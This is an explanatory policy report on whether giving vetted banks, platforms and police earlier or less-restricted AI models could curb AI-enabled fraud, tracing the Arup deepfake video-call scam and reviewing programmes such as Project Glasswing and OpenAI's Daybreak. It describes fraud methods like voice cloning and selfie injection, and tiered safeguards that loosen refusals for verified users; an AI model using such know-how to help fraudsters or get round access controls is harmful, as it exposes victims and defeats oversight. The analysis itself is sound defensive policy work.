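# Asymmetric model access for defenders as a strategy against AI-enabled fraud

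## AI-enabled fraud and what privileged model access means

AI-enabled fraud is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to deceive people or institutions out of money, for example through cloned voices, fake video or automated conversation. Defenders are the banks, payment firms, online platforms, telecoms companies and police whose job includes stopping it. Some AI developers now let chosen organisations use a model before the public can, or give them a version that refuses fewer requests. These arrangements developed in cybersecurity. Whether they would also reduce fraud depends on how a fraud works and where giving defenders a better model could change the outcome.

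### One fraud from start to finish

In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, paid HK$200 million to fraudsters after a video call in which every other participant was fake. The South China Morning Post reported that the city's police had not previously seen a fake video conference used in a scam of this kind. The case has since become a standard example of AI-enabled fraud, and enough details are public to trace the scheme stage by stage.

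Fraudsters first have to find a target. At Arup they chose a member of the finance department who could move large sums and a superior whose instructions that person would obey, the firm's UK-based chief financial officer. Most fraudsters are less selective. They email, text and call people in bulk and accept that few will answer. AI makes this much cheaper, according to *Testimony for the Record* (Griffin, 2026), a statement to the US Congress by the head of the Aspen Institute's work on inclusive finance. Language models write the opening messages and keep many victims talking at once, so one scammer can do what used to take a team. AI coding tools also let moderately skilled developers package text-message campaigns into kits for other criminals. At this stage only the telecoms firms, email providers and social media platforms that carry the messages can intervene, because the bank has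 nothing to examine yet.

The fraudster next needs a false identity. Police told Hong Kong Free Press (2024) that the Arup fraudsters took video and audio of the company's executives from YouTube and copied them with deepfake technology, which imitates a real person's face or voice. Criminals can also buy deepfakes. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise*, a Philadelphia Fed paper (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026), cites a Europol finding that some would pay $16,000 for a custom one. Simpler scams need only a profile picture. An image generator can supply a face that appears nowhere else online, so a reverse image search, the usual way to catch a stolen photograph, finds nothing. Platforms can remove fake profiles and advertisements, but they could have done little for Arup, because the fraudsters worked from genuine footage of its executives.

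The conversation began in mid-January with a message, apparently from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee had doubts, Fortune (2024) reported, but put them aside and joined a video call in which AI had generated the other participants. In slower scams, AI also generates the conversation. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes investment scammers who use AI to produce thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to its victim. That variety weakens filters that detect repeated text. According to the Republican majority on the US House Financial Services Committee, fraudsters also tend to move victims from the platform where they met to a less closely monitored app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. The first platform can then no longer monitor them.

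Then the victim pays. The Arup employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over about a week. AI contributes least at this stage because the victim makes the payments himself, and a bank that checked his identity would have found that he was who he claimed to be. A bank can instead look for odd patterns, such as unfamiliar payees or unusual sums, and hold the payment while somebody asks questions. The time it has to do so varies a good deal. Jagtiani and colleagues report that deepfake frauds often run from start to finish in under 90 minutes, whereas older wire fraud took two or three days. The Arup fraud was slower, and after the first transfer a bank or a colleague had fourteen more chances to stop it.

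Last, the fraudsters have to move the money out of reach. They usually do this through mule accounts, bank accounts used to receive, move or withdraw stolen funds. AI helps them open these accounts. A foreword to *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by the British banking trade body UK Finance, describes criminals who invent identities and use "selfie injections", feeding fabricated images into an identity check in place of a live camera picture. Employees of BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin wrote the foreword, and both companies have a commercial interest in the threat because they sell fraud-detection products. The bank that holds the receiving account can refuse to open it, or freeze it. The police can trace and seize what remains, if they hear in time. At Arup, the employee discovered the fraud only when he raised the transfers with headquarters, according to Dezeen. All 15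 payments had gone by the time the police received a report on 29 January, and they had made no arrests a week later.

The correct sum in this case is the HK$200 million given by the Hong Kong police, or about $25.6 million at 7.8 Hong Kong dollars to the US dollar, which is the figure in Fortune. Jagtiani and colleagues put it at nearly HK$25 million, or $3.2 million, almost certainly because of a currency error. Their source is a CNN story whose headline says a finance worker paid out "$25 million", in US dollars. Reading that amount as Hong Kong dollars and converting it to US dollars gives $3.2 million.

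### Persuading a person and breaching a system

Arup said that the fraudsters had not compromised any of its internal systems. This was authorised payment fraud, in which the fraudster persuades the victim to make the payment and so does not need to break into an account or system. A hacker, by contrast, gets in through a software flaw or with a stolen password and does not need the consent of the money's owner.

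Banks classify fraud by who approves the payment, which does not always show whether anybody was deceived. UK Finance counts a fraud as unauthorised when a third party carries out the transaction without the account holder's approval, yet many of these cases also begin with deception. Criminals persuade customers to read out the one-time passcodes that protect their cards, then spend the money themselves. Hacking and deception can also be combined in a single scheme. The House Financial Services Committee opens its account of American fraud with a case from December 2025, in which criminals probably broke into the email account of an Arkansas school district's finance director, where somebody moved a builder's genuine message to the trash. They then wrote to her from an address that differed from the builder's by one letter, and she wired the money. It is hard to say whether better software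 security or a more suspicious director would have been the surer defence.

American law still treats unauthorised payments very differently from those a customer was tricked into approving. A bank must generally bear the loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer, and a customer who reports it within two business days is liable for at most $50. If a fraudster tricked the customer into approving the payment, the bank has no legal duty to repay anything.

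The distinction also matters for model access because a defender who finds a flaw in a program can have it repaired, which protects everyone who installs the fix. When the weakness is that finance staff trust a familiar face on a video call, the defender can warn them or change the rules for approving payments, but has nothing to patch. Criminals seem to have noticed that people are the weaker target. In a press release from UK Finance (2026), Jonathan Frost of BioCatch described them as "shifting from hacking systems to manipulating people", and the loss figures support him, at least in Britain.

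### How much money, and how much of it involves AI

British banks and their customers lost £1.28 billion to payment fraud in 2025. Unauthorised losses fell by 5 per cent to £703.4 million, while authorised losses rose by 19 per cent to £576.4 million. The trend continued in the first half of 2026, when total losses reached £659.5 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Authorised fraud rose by 22 per cent on a year earlier to £316 million, while unauthorised fraud fell by 2 per cent. Authorised fraud now makes up about 48 per cent of the total, up from 35 per cent in 2020. It also takes much more from each victim, with an average loss of about £2,300 per case in 2025, compared with about £180 for unauthorised fraud.

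The Arup case is not typical of these losses. UK Finance has a separate category for fraudsters who pose as a company's chief executive or another senior figure, and losses in it were only £5.6 million in 2025, the lowest since 2021. Investment scam losses reached a record £221.5 million. Purchase, romance and advance-fee scams, in which the victim pays up front for a loan or prize that never comes, also set records. In all of these, victims pay the person they mean to pay but are wrong about what they will get in return, so a bank's warning that the account name does not match does not protect them.

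American totals are larger than the British ones and come from public complaints rather than from banks. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded losses of $20.9 billion in 2025, 26 per cent more than in 2024. About $17.7 billion of this was what the bureau calls cyber-enabled fraud. The largest categories were investment scams ($8.6 billion) and business email compromise ($3.0 billion), in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payments. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, received more than three million fraud reports that year, with losses of $15.9 billion. One victim may complain to both agencies, so the totals should not be added together.

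These figures also leave out losses that victims never report. The House Financial Services Committee raises the FTC figure for 2025 to an estimated $196 billion to include them, but that estimate appears to be for 2024. Griffin gives the same $196 billion alongside complaint totals of about $16 billion and $12 billion, which are the 2024 figures for the FBI and the FTC. For either year, the estimated unreported losses are many times the reported ones.

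It is much harder to say how much of this involves AI. The best official figures come from the FBI, which received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025. They reported losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of all losses reported to IC3. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of that, and business email compromise for only $30 million, slightly more than the fraudsters took from Arup in a week.

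The 4 per cent could be too low or too high. It depends on victims noticing AI and mentioning it, and a good clone goes unnoticed. But a complaint that mentions AI does not show that the fraud would have failed without it. The FBI leans towards an undercount, arguing that total investment losses of more than $8 billion show that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. However, the gap between $632 million and $8.6 billion is just as compatible with scammers who used no AI. The bureau's tables for older victims show that it did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to consult.

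Other sources measure AI's role even less precisely. Jagtiani and colleagues support their claim that AI-enabled fraud is rising with a survey in which 79 per cent of institutions had suffered attempted or actual payments fraud in 2024, but that figure covers fraud of every kind, whether or not AI was involved. UK Finance's main tables sort losses by type of scam, not by the technology used. AI probably plays a part in a growing share of fraud, since criminals have strong reasons to use it and investigators keep finding that they do. But nobody has a sound measure of that share, so any estimate of what better-equipped defenders could save is uncertain too.

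### Earlier access and stronger access

Privileged access is access to a model that is earlier or stronger than the public's.

Earlier access means using a model before its public release. For example, a bank that received a new voice model three months early could test cloned voices against its telephone identity checks and replace the checks that failed before criminals could use the same model. After the release, the bank's only remaining advantage would be the changes it had already made.

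Stronger access has no such end date. The developer may give a defender a more capable model than the public has, or the same model with fewer refusals. Developers use safeguards such as refusals, filters and monitoring to prevent misuse, but these can also obstruct honest users. For example, a fraud team might request two hundred convincing messages from a grandson in trouble so that it can train its staff or test a filter. A scammer would make the same request. The developer cannot tell them apart from the words alone, so it has to find out who is asking. In a trusted access programme, the developer checks who a user is and what the work is for before granting privileged access. The programme can offer both kinds of access at once, for instance an unreleased model with some of its refusals removed.

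Developers can also help defenders without giving them a better model than anyone else has. First, they can supply a finished detection tool. Payment firms already sell such tools, including one from Mastercard that scores a transfer before the money moves so that the sending bank can pause it. The bank receives only the score and cannot use the underlying model for anything else. Second, developers can share information about misuse, as OpenAI does in its public reports on criminals who use its models. Griffin quotes OpenAI's estimate that people use its models to detect scams up to three times as often as criminals use them to run scams, but this estimate counts uses and is weak evidence of money saved. Third, developers can give grants and computing credits, which make a model cheaper for defenders but don't stop criminals from buying the same one.

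The large programmes that grant privileged access are for cybersecurity, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, and, more recently, for the life sciences. A bank that joins a cybersecurity programme gets help securing its software. This will stop some unauthorised fraud, but it does not help the bank recognise a customer who is about to send his savings to a scammer he met online.

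Griffin describes an anti-fraud partnership between OpenAI and the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an international anti-fraud organisation. They are building Scam.org, where consumers can check whether something looks like a scam. The tool does not give any bank, platform or police force a model that others lack. Most of the experience with privileged access therefore comes from people who look for flaws in code, and it has to be applied to fraud with some care.

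## The case for giving a few vetted defenders access first

People who favour privileged access assume that criminals will eventually get any new AI ability. The developer that reaches it first can keep it from them for a while, but its competitors are not far behind. In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months many other AI companies would have models as good at hacking as its own, and could release them without safeguards. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, estimate from past trends that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, trail the best models by about eight months.

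If that is right, the developer can only choose who gets the ability first. Withholding the model from everyone leaves defenders unprepared for attacks that will come anyway. Releasing it to everyone at once probably helps attackers sooner, because they face fewer regulatory and operational constraints, according to *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The memo is about hacking, but the point also applies to fraud. A scammer can try a new voice model the day it comes out, and he loses little if half his calls fail. A bank has to test the model, satisfy its lawyers and connect it to systems that may be decades old.

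If only a small group of defenders has access, the developer can check who they are, keep records of what they ask the model to do and cut off anyone who misuses it. This is much harder with millions of users. The developer can also pick defenders whose work protects other people, such as the maker of a widely used operating system.

Anderljung and Hazell (2023) made an earlier version of this argument. They listed automated fraud among the harms that AI was already causing, and argued that developers should sometimes control who can use certain models. They also recognized the main drawback, that a restriction can prevent more legitimate use than misuse. Privileged access partly addresses this problem by keeping the restriction for the public and exempting the people with the best reasons to use the model.

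Fraudsters can already clone voices, fake video and automate conversations, so it is too late to give banks those abilities first. A head start could only help defenders with something criminals do not yet have, such as a model much better than today's at winning a stranger's trust.

### Buying time to adapt

Researchers call the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous ability and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During this time, the developer restricts the ability and lets defenders prepare. By the time other developers catch up and criminals get a similar model, defenders have already removed many of the weaknesses it could exploit. The main attraction of the idea is that the restriction can be temporary.

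Early access suits software security because a patch written in the second month of the buffer still works in the tenth. Some fraud defences also last, such as dropping a voice-recognition check that a new model can defeat, or requiring staff to call back on a known number before making a large transfer. A detector trained to recognise one voice model's output is less durable because it may fail when the next model arrives.

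Neither the call-back rule nor the decision to drop voice recognition requires any AI. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that the buffer should be used for much more than setting good AI against bad AI. Her examples come from cybersecurity and include a large programme to teach operators of critical infrastructure about the attacks they are likely to face. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues more broadly that society must adapt to advanced AI as well as limit what it can do.

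Ee and Kraprayoon, who support managed access, warn that the time it gives defenders will be wasted if the model is all they have. They compare this period to a Covid-19 lockdown. China kept the virus out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and too few elderly people took them, so a wave of deaths followed when it lifted its restrictions. A government that relied on restricted models without preparing hospitals and water companies could expect something similar when the limits on access stopped working.

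Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to do three things with the head start. The first is to decide which defenders need help most urgently. The second is to turn the model into a tool those defenders can use. A hospital, for example, needs one that works with its equipment and does not interrupt care. ARPA-H, a US government health research agency, is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems, and on simulated hospitals to test them in. The third is to get the tools to organisations that cannot install them alone, if necessary by sending engineers to work there. Ee and Kraprayoon observe that these organisations compete for security staff with richer employers, such as those in the financial sector. A large bank is therefore better able than most organisations to use a head start, while a small bank or a police force probably needs the kind of help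 a hospital does.

A defender's useful lead is the part of its head start that remains after vetting, building and deployment, and it can be short. If criminals get an equivalent model after eight months, a bank that spends two months on vetting and five on building and testing a new check has a useful lead of one month. There is little evidence on how well institutions use this time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to make society more resilient to AI as "uneven and largely untested".

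Ee and Kraprayoon also accept that the buffer has costs even when defenders use it well. It delays the benefits of a new model for everyone else, makes the developer's claims about the model hard to check, and divides organisations into those with access and those without. They still expect the approach to spread beyond cybersecurity, because developers' safety policies already track other dangerous abilities, including persuasion, which matters most for authorised payment fraud.

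### Differential access, step by step

The most detailed plan for choosing defenders is differential access, which researchers at IAPS proposed in May 2025. They define it as shaping access to AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities so that cyber defenders gain an advantage. Ee and Kraprayoon, who worked on the proposal, explain that the "differential" is the gap between attackers and defenders. A developer can widen the gap by keeping a model from attackers or by helping defenders use it.

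IAPS describes three approaches, which become stricter as the model becomes more dangerous:

- **Promote Access** is for lower-risk abilities. The developer makes the model widely available, perhaps as an open-weight release, and encourages defenders to adopt it with early access, discounts or technical help.
- **Manage Access** is for medium-risk abilities. Users get different permissions according to who they are. In the researchers' example, a major software supplier could use the model with minimal safeguards. A smaller security firm could ask it to show that a flaw is exploitable but could not ask for a plan of attack on a named target. Everyone else would get the ordinary safeguards.
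- **Deny by Default** is for the highest-risk abilities, such as those that would let a criminal gang attack like a well-funded state. Only a few defenders get the model, and in the extreme case only the developer and governments do. The developer should still look for ways to help the rest, for instance by testing their systems for them.

The developer chooses one of the three approaches and puts it into practice in six steps. First, it assesses what the model can do in attack and defence, and what other companies might build on it. Second, it sets a specific goal. "Reduce security flaws in open-source software" is too broad, because it does not specify whether the people who write the code or the people who test it should have the model. Third, the developer assesses possible defenders and selects some of them. Fourth, it chooses an approach. Fifth, it sets policies such as early access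 periods and training. Sixth, it adds technical controls such as identity checks, filters and monitoring. One suggestion for the early access period is an industry-wide rule that gives major software developers 90 days to search their own systems with a new tool.

A defender's priority depends on its maturity and criticality. Maturity is its ability to secure and use the model. Criticality is how much other organisations or essential services depend on it. Defenders that score high on both are "Keystone Defenders", such as Apple, Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike and national cybersecurity agencies. They share first priority with "Low-Maturity Critical Actors", such as many power companies, which are critical but lack the staff to use the model well. The developer would often help a power company through its existing security suppliers. Second priority goes to "Force Multipliers",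 such as independent researchers, who are skilled but less critical. The researchers strongly recommend that nobody receive advanced abilities without meeting a baseline, which includes moderately good security, a record of resolving incidents and no history of malicious behaviour or major regulatory violations.

The proposal ends with four example schemes, all for cybersecurity. The last column of the table adds what each might look like for fraud.

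| Scheme | Approach | How it works in cybersecurity | A possible counterpart for fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator for infrastructure security firms | Promote Access | Many start-ups and established suppliers get early access and financial help to build tools for sectors such as energy | Early access and credits for companies that supply fraud detection to small banks |
| Dual-use authorisation for researchers | Manage Access | A large number of vetted researchers can request attack code that the model refuses to write for others | Vetted researchers can generate scam messages and cloned voices to test filters |
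| Rapid response force | Manage Access | A small group of Keystone Defenders looks for flaws in its own products and builds new defences | The largest banks, platforms and phone networks test their checks against an unreleased model |
| Adversarial testing as a service | Deny by Default | The model's owner, perhaps a government, stages attacks on defenders' systems and reports the weaknesses | The owner stages scams against a bank's staff and controls, and reports which ones worked |

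The last scheme may suit fraud better than it suits hacking, because a bank can learn which deceptions work on its customers without owning a system built to deceive them.

### A bank, a messaging platform and a police unit

The six steps are difficult to apply to fraud defenders even before anyone ranks them, because the researchers suggest rating a model by its cybersecurity skill. They use a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The scale runs from 0, for no skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. If a model scores 2 in one area and 5 in another, the developer should act on the 5. But a model that is poor at hacking can be very good at deceiving people. The developer would see its low score and conclude that it should promote the model widely.

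The researchers include social engineering, the manipulation of people to get into a system, in their list of offensive skills. However, they group it with finding and exploiting software flaws, and the defensive skill they set against the whole group is developing secure software and fixing weaknesses. That skill does little to help a bank whose customer has decided to trust a scammer. A version for fraud would need its own scale, perhaps based on how often a model can persuade test subjects to send money, and its own goal, such as stopping investment scams before the second payment.

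With such a goal in place, a large bank would rank well because it has security staff, strict controls and a central role in payments. The baseline could still exclude it if the developer read the rule on regulatory violations literally, since regulators fine large banks fairly often. The more serious problem is that the criteria measure criticality by the damage that would follow if somebody disabled or broke into the bank, which may have little to do with how much stolen money passes through it. A small bank that lets criminals open mule accounts could matter more to fraudsters than a large one with careful checks. A bank's improved fraud detection also protects mainly its own customers, whereas a software supplier's fix protects all of its users. The closest thing to a Keystone Defender against fraud may be a payment network or a supplier that screens transfers for hundreds of banks.

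A messaging platform with a billion users would probably rank above the bank, because it has excellent engineers and its size counts heavily under criticality. The researchers assume that such private companies have strong reasons to adopt defensive AI, because a break-in would threaten their intellectual property and their users' trust. That reasoning is weaker for fraud, where the platform keeps working and its user loses the money. Also, if messages are end-to-end encrypted, so that only the sender and recipient can read them, the platform cannot run a better model over the conversation. It would have to rely on users' reports and on signs such as a new account that contacts hundreds of strangers.

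The police fraud unit fits the criteria worst. The Keystone Defenders include government agencies, but these specialise in cybersecurity. Market share, number of users and dependence on a product barely apply to a team of detectives, and many units would struggle to show experience with AI. A unit that scores low on both maturity and criticality fits none of the three priority groups. Yet it can do things neither company can, such as arrest a suspect or compel several banks to hand over their records. Monitoring would also be awkward, because the developer's logs could contain evidence and victims' names. The IAPS researchers recognise this conflict between oversight and confidentiality in cybersecurity and suggest encryption methods that might ease it. The police would probably find it simpler to receive finished analysis from a specialist with access to the model.

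### How Project Glasswing worked

The first large test of these ideas began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. The company had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It gave the model to selected organisations for defence rather than releasing it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners. Seven are large technology companies: Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom. The others are the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the Linux Foundation, and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, for a total of roughly 50. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that this closely resembles the rapid response force in the 2025 proposal, which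 had given Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as examples.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so partners could run the model at scale without paying at first, and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and $125 per million output tokens. In return, partners would share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. Anthropic listed the intended work as searching code for flaws, testing finished programs, securing devices and staging attacks on the partners' own systems, and did not include work on fraud.

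JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners, and was included as an owner of important software. Fifth Third, a large American bank, joined soon afterwards. PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* reports that the bank's chief financial officer, Bryan Preston, attributes the invitation to its role in the payments system, including its payroll processing and a prepaid card that carries federal benefits. This role makes the bank critical in IAPS's sense, because a successful attack on it could stop millions of people from being paid.

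Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026) describes the only published case of fraud. A criminal took over the email account of a partner bank's customer and made phone calls under a false identity. Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and prevent a fraudulent wire transfer of $1.5 million. This is direct evidence that a restricted model can be useful against fraud, but it is a single success, chosen by the company that sells the model. Anthropic does not explain how the model helped identify the transfer, whether the bank's existing checks would have caught it, or how many honest payments the model flagged. It is also unclear whether the bank needed a restricted model, because Anthropic had no reason to keep the ability to spot suspicious payments from the public.

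In June, after partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet its security requirements before using the model. The new members came from industries with little representation in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications, and many supplied software to other organisations. Anthropic chose them because an attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A fraud defender would find it hard to qualify on that basis, because crimes such as romance scams, though very harmful, affect one person at a time and don't involve an attack on the bank's code.

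Anthropic gave two main reasons for expanding the programme. The first was that similar models would soon be available elsewhere, so many more defenders, eventually hundreds of thousands, needed to prepare. The second was that finding flaws was no longer the slow part of the work, so the programme had to give more help with checking and repairing them. The company could not release Mythos Preview to the general public because at that point neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

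By August, Anthropic had found a way to reach more defenders without giving them direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access carries the greatest risk because a malicious user can steer the model towards an attack. Anthropic therefore began putting the model inside security products, where customers submit code and receive suggested repairs but cannot ask for anything else. The same design would work for fraud prevention, where payment firms already sell banks tools that return only a score.

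### From a head start to a set of permissions

The exclusive period for Mythos-class models lasted about nine weeks, until Anthropic launched two of them on 9 June 2026, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for selected defenders. The current versions, dated 9 November, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organisations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

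In April, partners had a model that nobody outside the programme could use. They now get the public's model with fewer refusals, at the same price. The two versions differ little on tasks where the safeguards rarely intervene. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the restricted version, Mythos, scored 75.3 per cent on a test of scientific research tasks, and the public version, Fable, scored 74.6 per cent. A bank that wants help reading transaction records or customers' messages would therefore probably gain little from using Mythos instead of Fable. Criminals can open Fable accounts too, although Anthropic's rules forbid them to use it for fraud. The split gives defenders no obvious advantage in the skills that matter most for persuading a victim.

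Users get the stronger permissions through one of two programmes, one for the life sciences and one for security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the security programme's three tiers, which have been in place since October. Defense Access is the broadest and covers tasks such as responding to incidents and analysing malicious software. Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers and individual researchers can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that stage authorised attacks, with up to 75 users each. Specialized Access allows up to 25 users to test systems whose failure would be especially serious, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move into this third tier.

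Applicants to Defense Access must prove their identity, describe their work and attest to security measures, which become stricter in the higher tiers. Anthropic normally keeps their data for a period to look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt, and it can withdraw access at any time. Supporters of limiting access to a small group have this kind of vetting and monitoring in mind. But Defense Access is no longer very small, since an individual with a paid subscription can apply with a passport and a phone.

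Fraud investigators are not among the groups that Anthropic names, but some could still qualify. A bank employee who analyses malicious software used to steal passwords does security work, and a police cybercrime unit could apply as a government team. The programme's Specialized Access also covers tests of the infrastructure that moves money between banks. Those tests check whether somebody could break into the transfer system, but the fraudsters who took Arup's money did not do it that way.

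Admission would also give a fraud team little that it lacks. The programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic's general rules on use still apply in every tier. No tier is designed for a team that wants two hundred convincing messages posing as a grandson in trouble, so the team would have to rely on its request counting as an authorised red-team simulation.

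## The case for wide access, with identity checks or without restriction

A week after Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, OpenAI announced that it would open its own security programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI agreed that a model with few refusals should not go to the general public, but it wanted to admit any defender who could pass an identity check. Other critics of limiting access to small groups also object to identity checks, arguing that restrictions burden defenders more than attackers and that defenders are better off with models they can download and run themselves. Both positions come from cybersecurity, and nobody has yet properly tried either against fraud.

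### How Trusted Access for Cyber works

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 because its safeguards were getting in the way of honest work. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in his code. The user may plan to repair the code or to hack into it. The problem grew as developers tightened their safeguards. By August, many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

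To get fewer refusals from OpenAI's models, an individual must have a paid account, pass an identity check and use a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is the one logging in. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed check. An organisation must describe its security work, and the employee who applies on its behalf must show a government identity document. OpenAI reviews every application, and a company cannot secure access by signing a large contract.

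OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. It has two main tiers, Blue for ordinary defensive work and Red for staged attacks and advanced research. OpenAI described the rules as follows at the end of November 2026:

| Access | Who can have it | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Anyone | General models with ordinary safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra |
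| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra too, and a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a separate approval | The newest specialised model |

The tiers differ most on requests that look like attacks. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three versions of a model on the same kind of work. The public version refused to write an attack on a published software flaw. The version for verified users wrote the attack and a vulnerable server to test it on, but would not run it against a live website. The specialised version built a tool for attacking live targets and tried it on a test service.

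OpenAI later measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or linking several flaws into one attack. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent of them, while the public model completed 1.5 per cent with its usual filters and 2.0 per cent under Daybreak Blue. Blue removes the filters around the model but not the refusals OpenAI trained into it. The tier open to individuals is therefore much more restrictive than the phrase "trusted access" suggests.

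By September, thousands of defenders at 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). That is about ten times as many organisations as Project Glasswing had after its June expansion. Daybreak's users include law enforcement bodies, and *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names* (Tarre, 2026) lists Bank of America, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley among the first participants. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, and community and regional banks are among its priorities. Many of the institutions that deal with fraud therefore already belong to the programme, but they joined to review code, investigate break-ins and repair flaws. OpenAI does not list fraud detection among the uses.

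The terms make it hard to extend the programme that far. OpenAI allows a participant's own staff to use the models only for authorised security work, and forbids the participant from sharing or selling access. It can suspend anyone at its discretion, without a refund. If someone misuses a participant's credentials and a third party claims damages, the participant must pay, without the usual limits on its liability. A participant also may not build the access into a product for customers, so a bank could not use it to run an app that warns people about scams.

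The terms also prohibit "social engineering", which describes almost every authorised payment fraud. They allow harmless research and the planning of simulated attacks, if the work does not give "actionable assistance for abuse". Government agencies face a stricter rule that forbids phishing. A police unit would need legal advice before using a model to write fake bank messages for a training exercise.

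### Fairness and numbers

OpenAI's first argument for wide access is fairness. It wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants to grant access using clear criteria and identity checks, which it can automate over time. A developer that picks its partners by hand will probably start with companies it already knows, which are unlikely to include a small bank. The bank could at least apply if the criteria were published.

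However, the criteria are less objective than this suggests. OpenAI also considers how far an applicant can "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a matter of judgement. This criterion resembles the IAPS researchers' ranking of defenders by how many others depend on them. Individuals who fail the identity check cannot find out why, because support staff are not allowed to discuss the details. The process is probably still fairer than an invitation, but applicants have little chance of proving that they were treated unfairly.

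OpenAI's second argument is that defence improves with the number of defenders. This makes sense for software, where a single fix protects every user. OpenAI reports that its code-scanning tool, Codex Security, had helped fix more than 3,000 serious flaws by April. But someone has to check each report of a flaw, and the volunteers who maintain open-source software are struggling with the volume. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, recently announced a month's break from reviewing reports.

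The number of banks with access matters for fraud because a scammer needs only one bank that will open a mule account for him. A programme that reaches the one careless bank could prevent more fraud than one that gives twenty careful banks a better model. Provided that the model improves banks' checks, this is a stronger argument for wide access than any in OpenAI's account of cybersecurity.

The public can also count as defenders. In OpenAI's *Event Recap*, the company's Jack Stubbs argues that giving everyone a reliable scam checker would prevent more harm than banning scammers' accounts. His argument supports wide access to an ordinary model, since checking whether a text message is genuine doesn't require a model with reduced refusals.

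OpenAI has not fully applied its own principle to GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reported that the company released the model in November only to a small group of approved customers. Their requests must come from approved networks by default, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026), and the company planned to admit the rest of the Red tier over the following weeks. Google also started with vetted defenders when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September. Anthropic moved towards wider access in October with the three tiers it announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The companies now disagree more about how quickly to let others in than about whether to begin with a small group.

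### The argument against gating

Jaya Baloo, the chief operating officer and head of security at the cybersecurity company Aisle, thinks that gating, or restricting who can use a capable model, mostly hurts defenders. In the Help Net Security interview *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, she first gives the best case for gating. A capable model lets a beginner draw on years of expertise, and access controls slow its spread and raise costs for criminals, even if they do not stop the most determined ones.

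Baloo then argues that this overlooks how security teams work. They need to understand an attack to judge how serious it is and plan a response, so a model that will not discuss attacks is of limited use to them. They are also short of time, staff and money, and have to get purchases approved, while attackers have few such constraints. Baloo compares the restrictions to the American export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which in her view mainly delayed defenders. She would ask whether a tool helps defenders more overall than it helps attackers, rather than whether it could help an attacker at all, since almost any security tool could.

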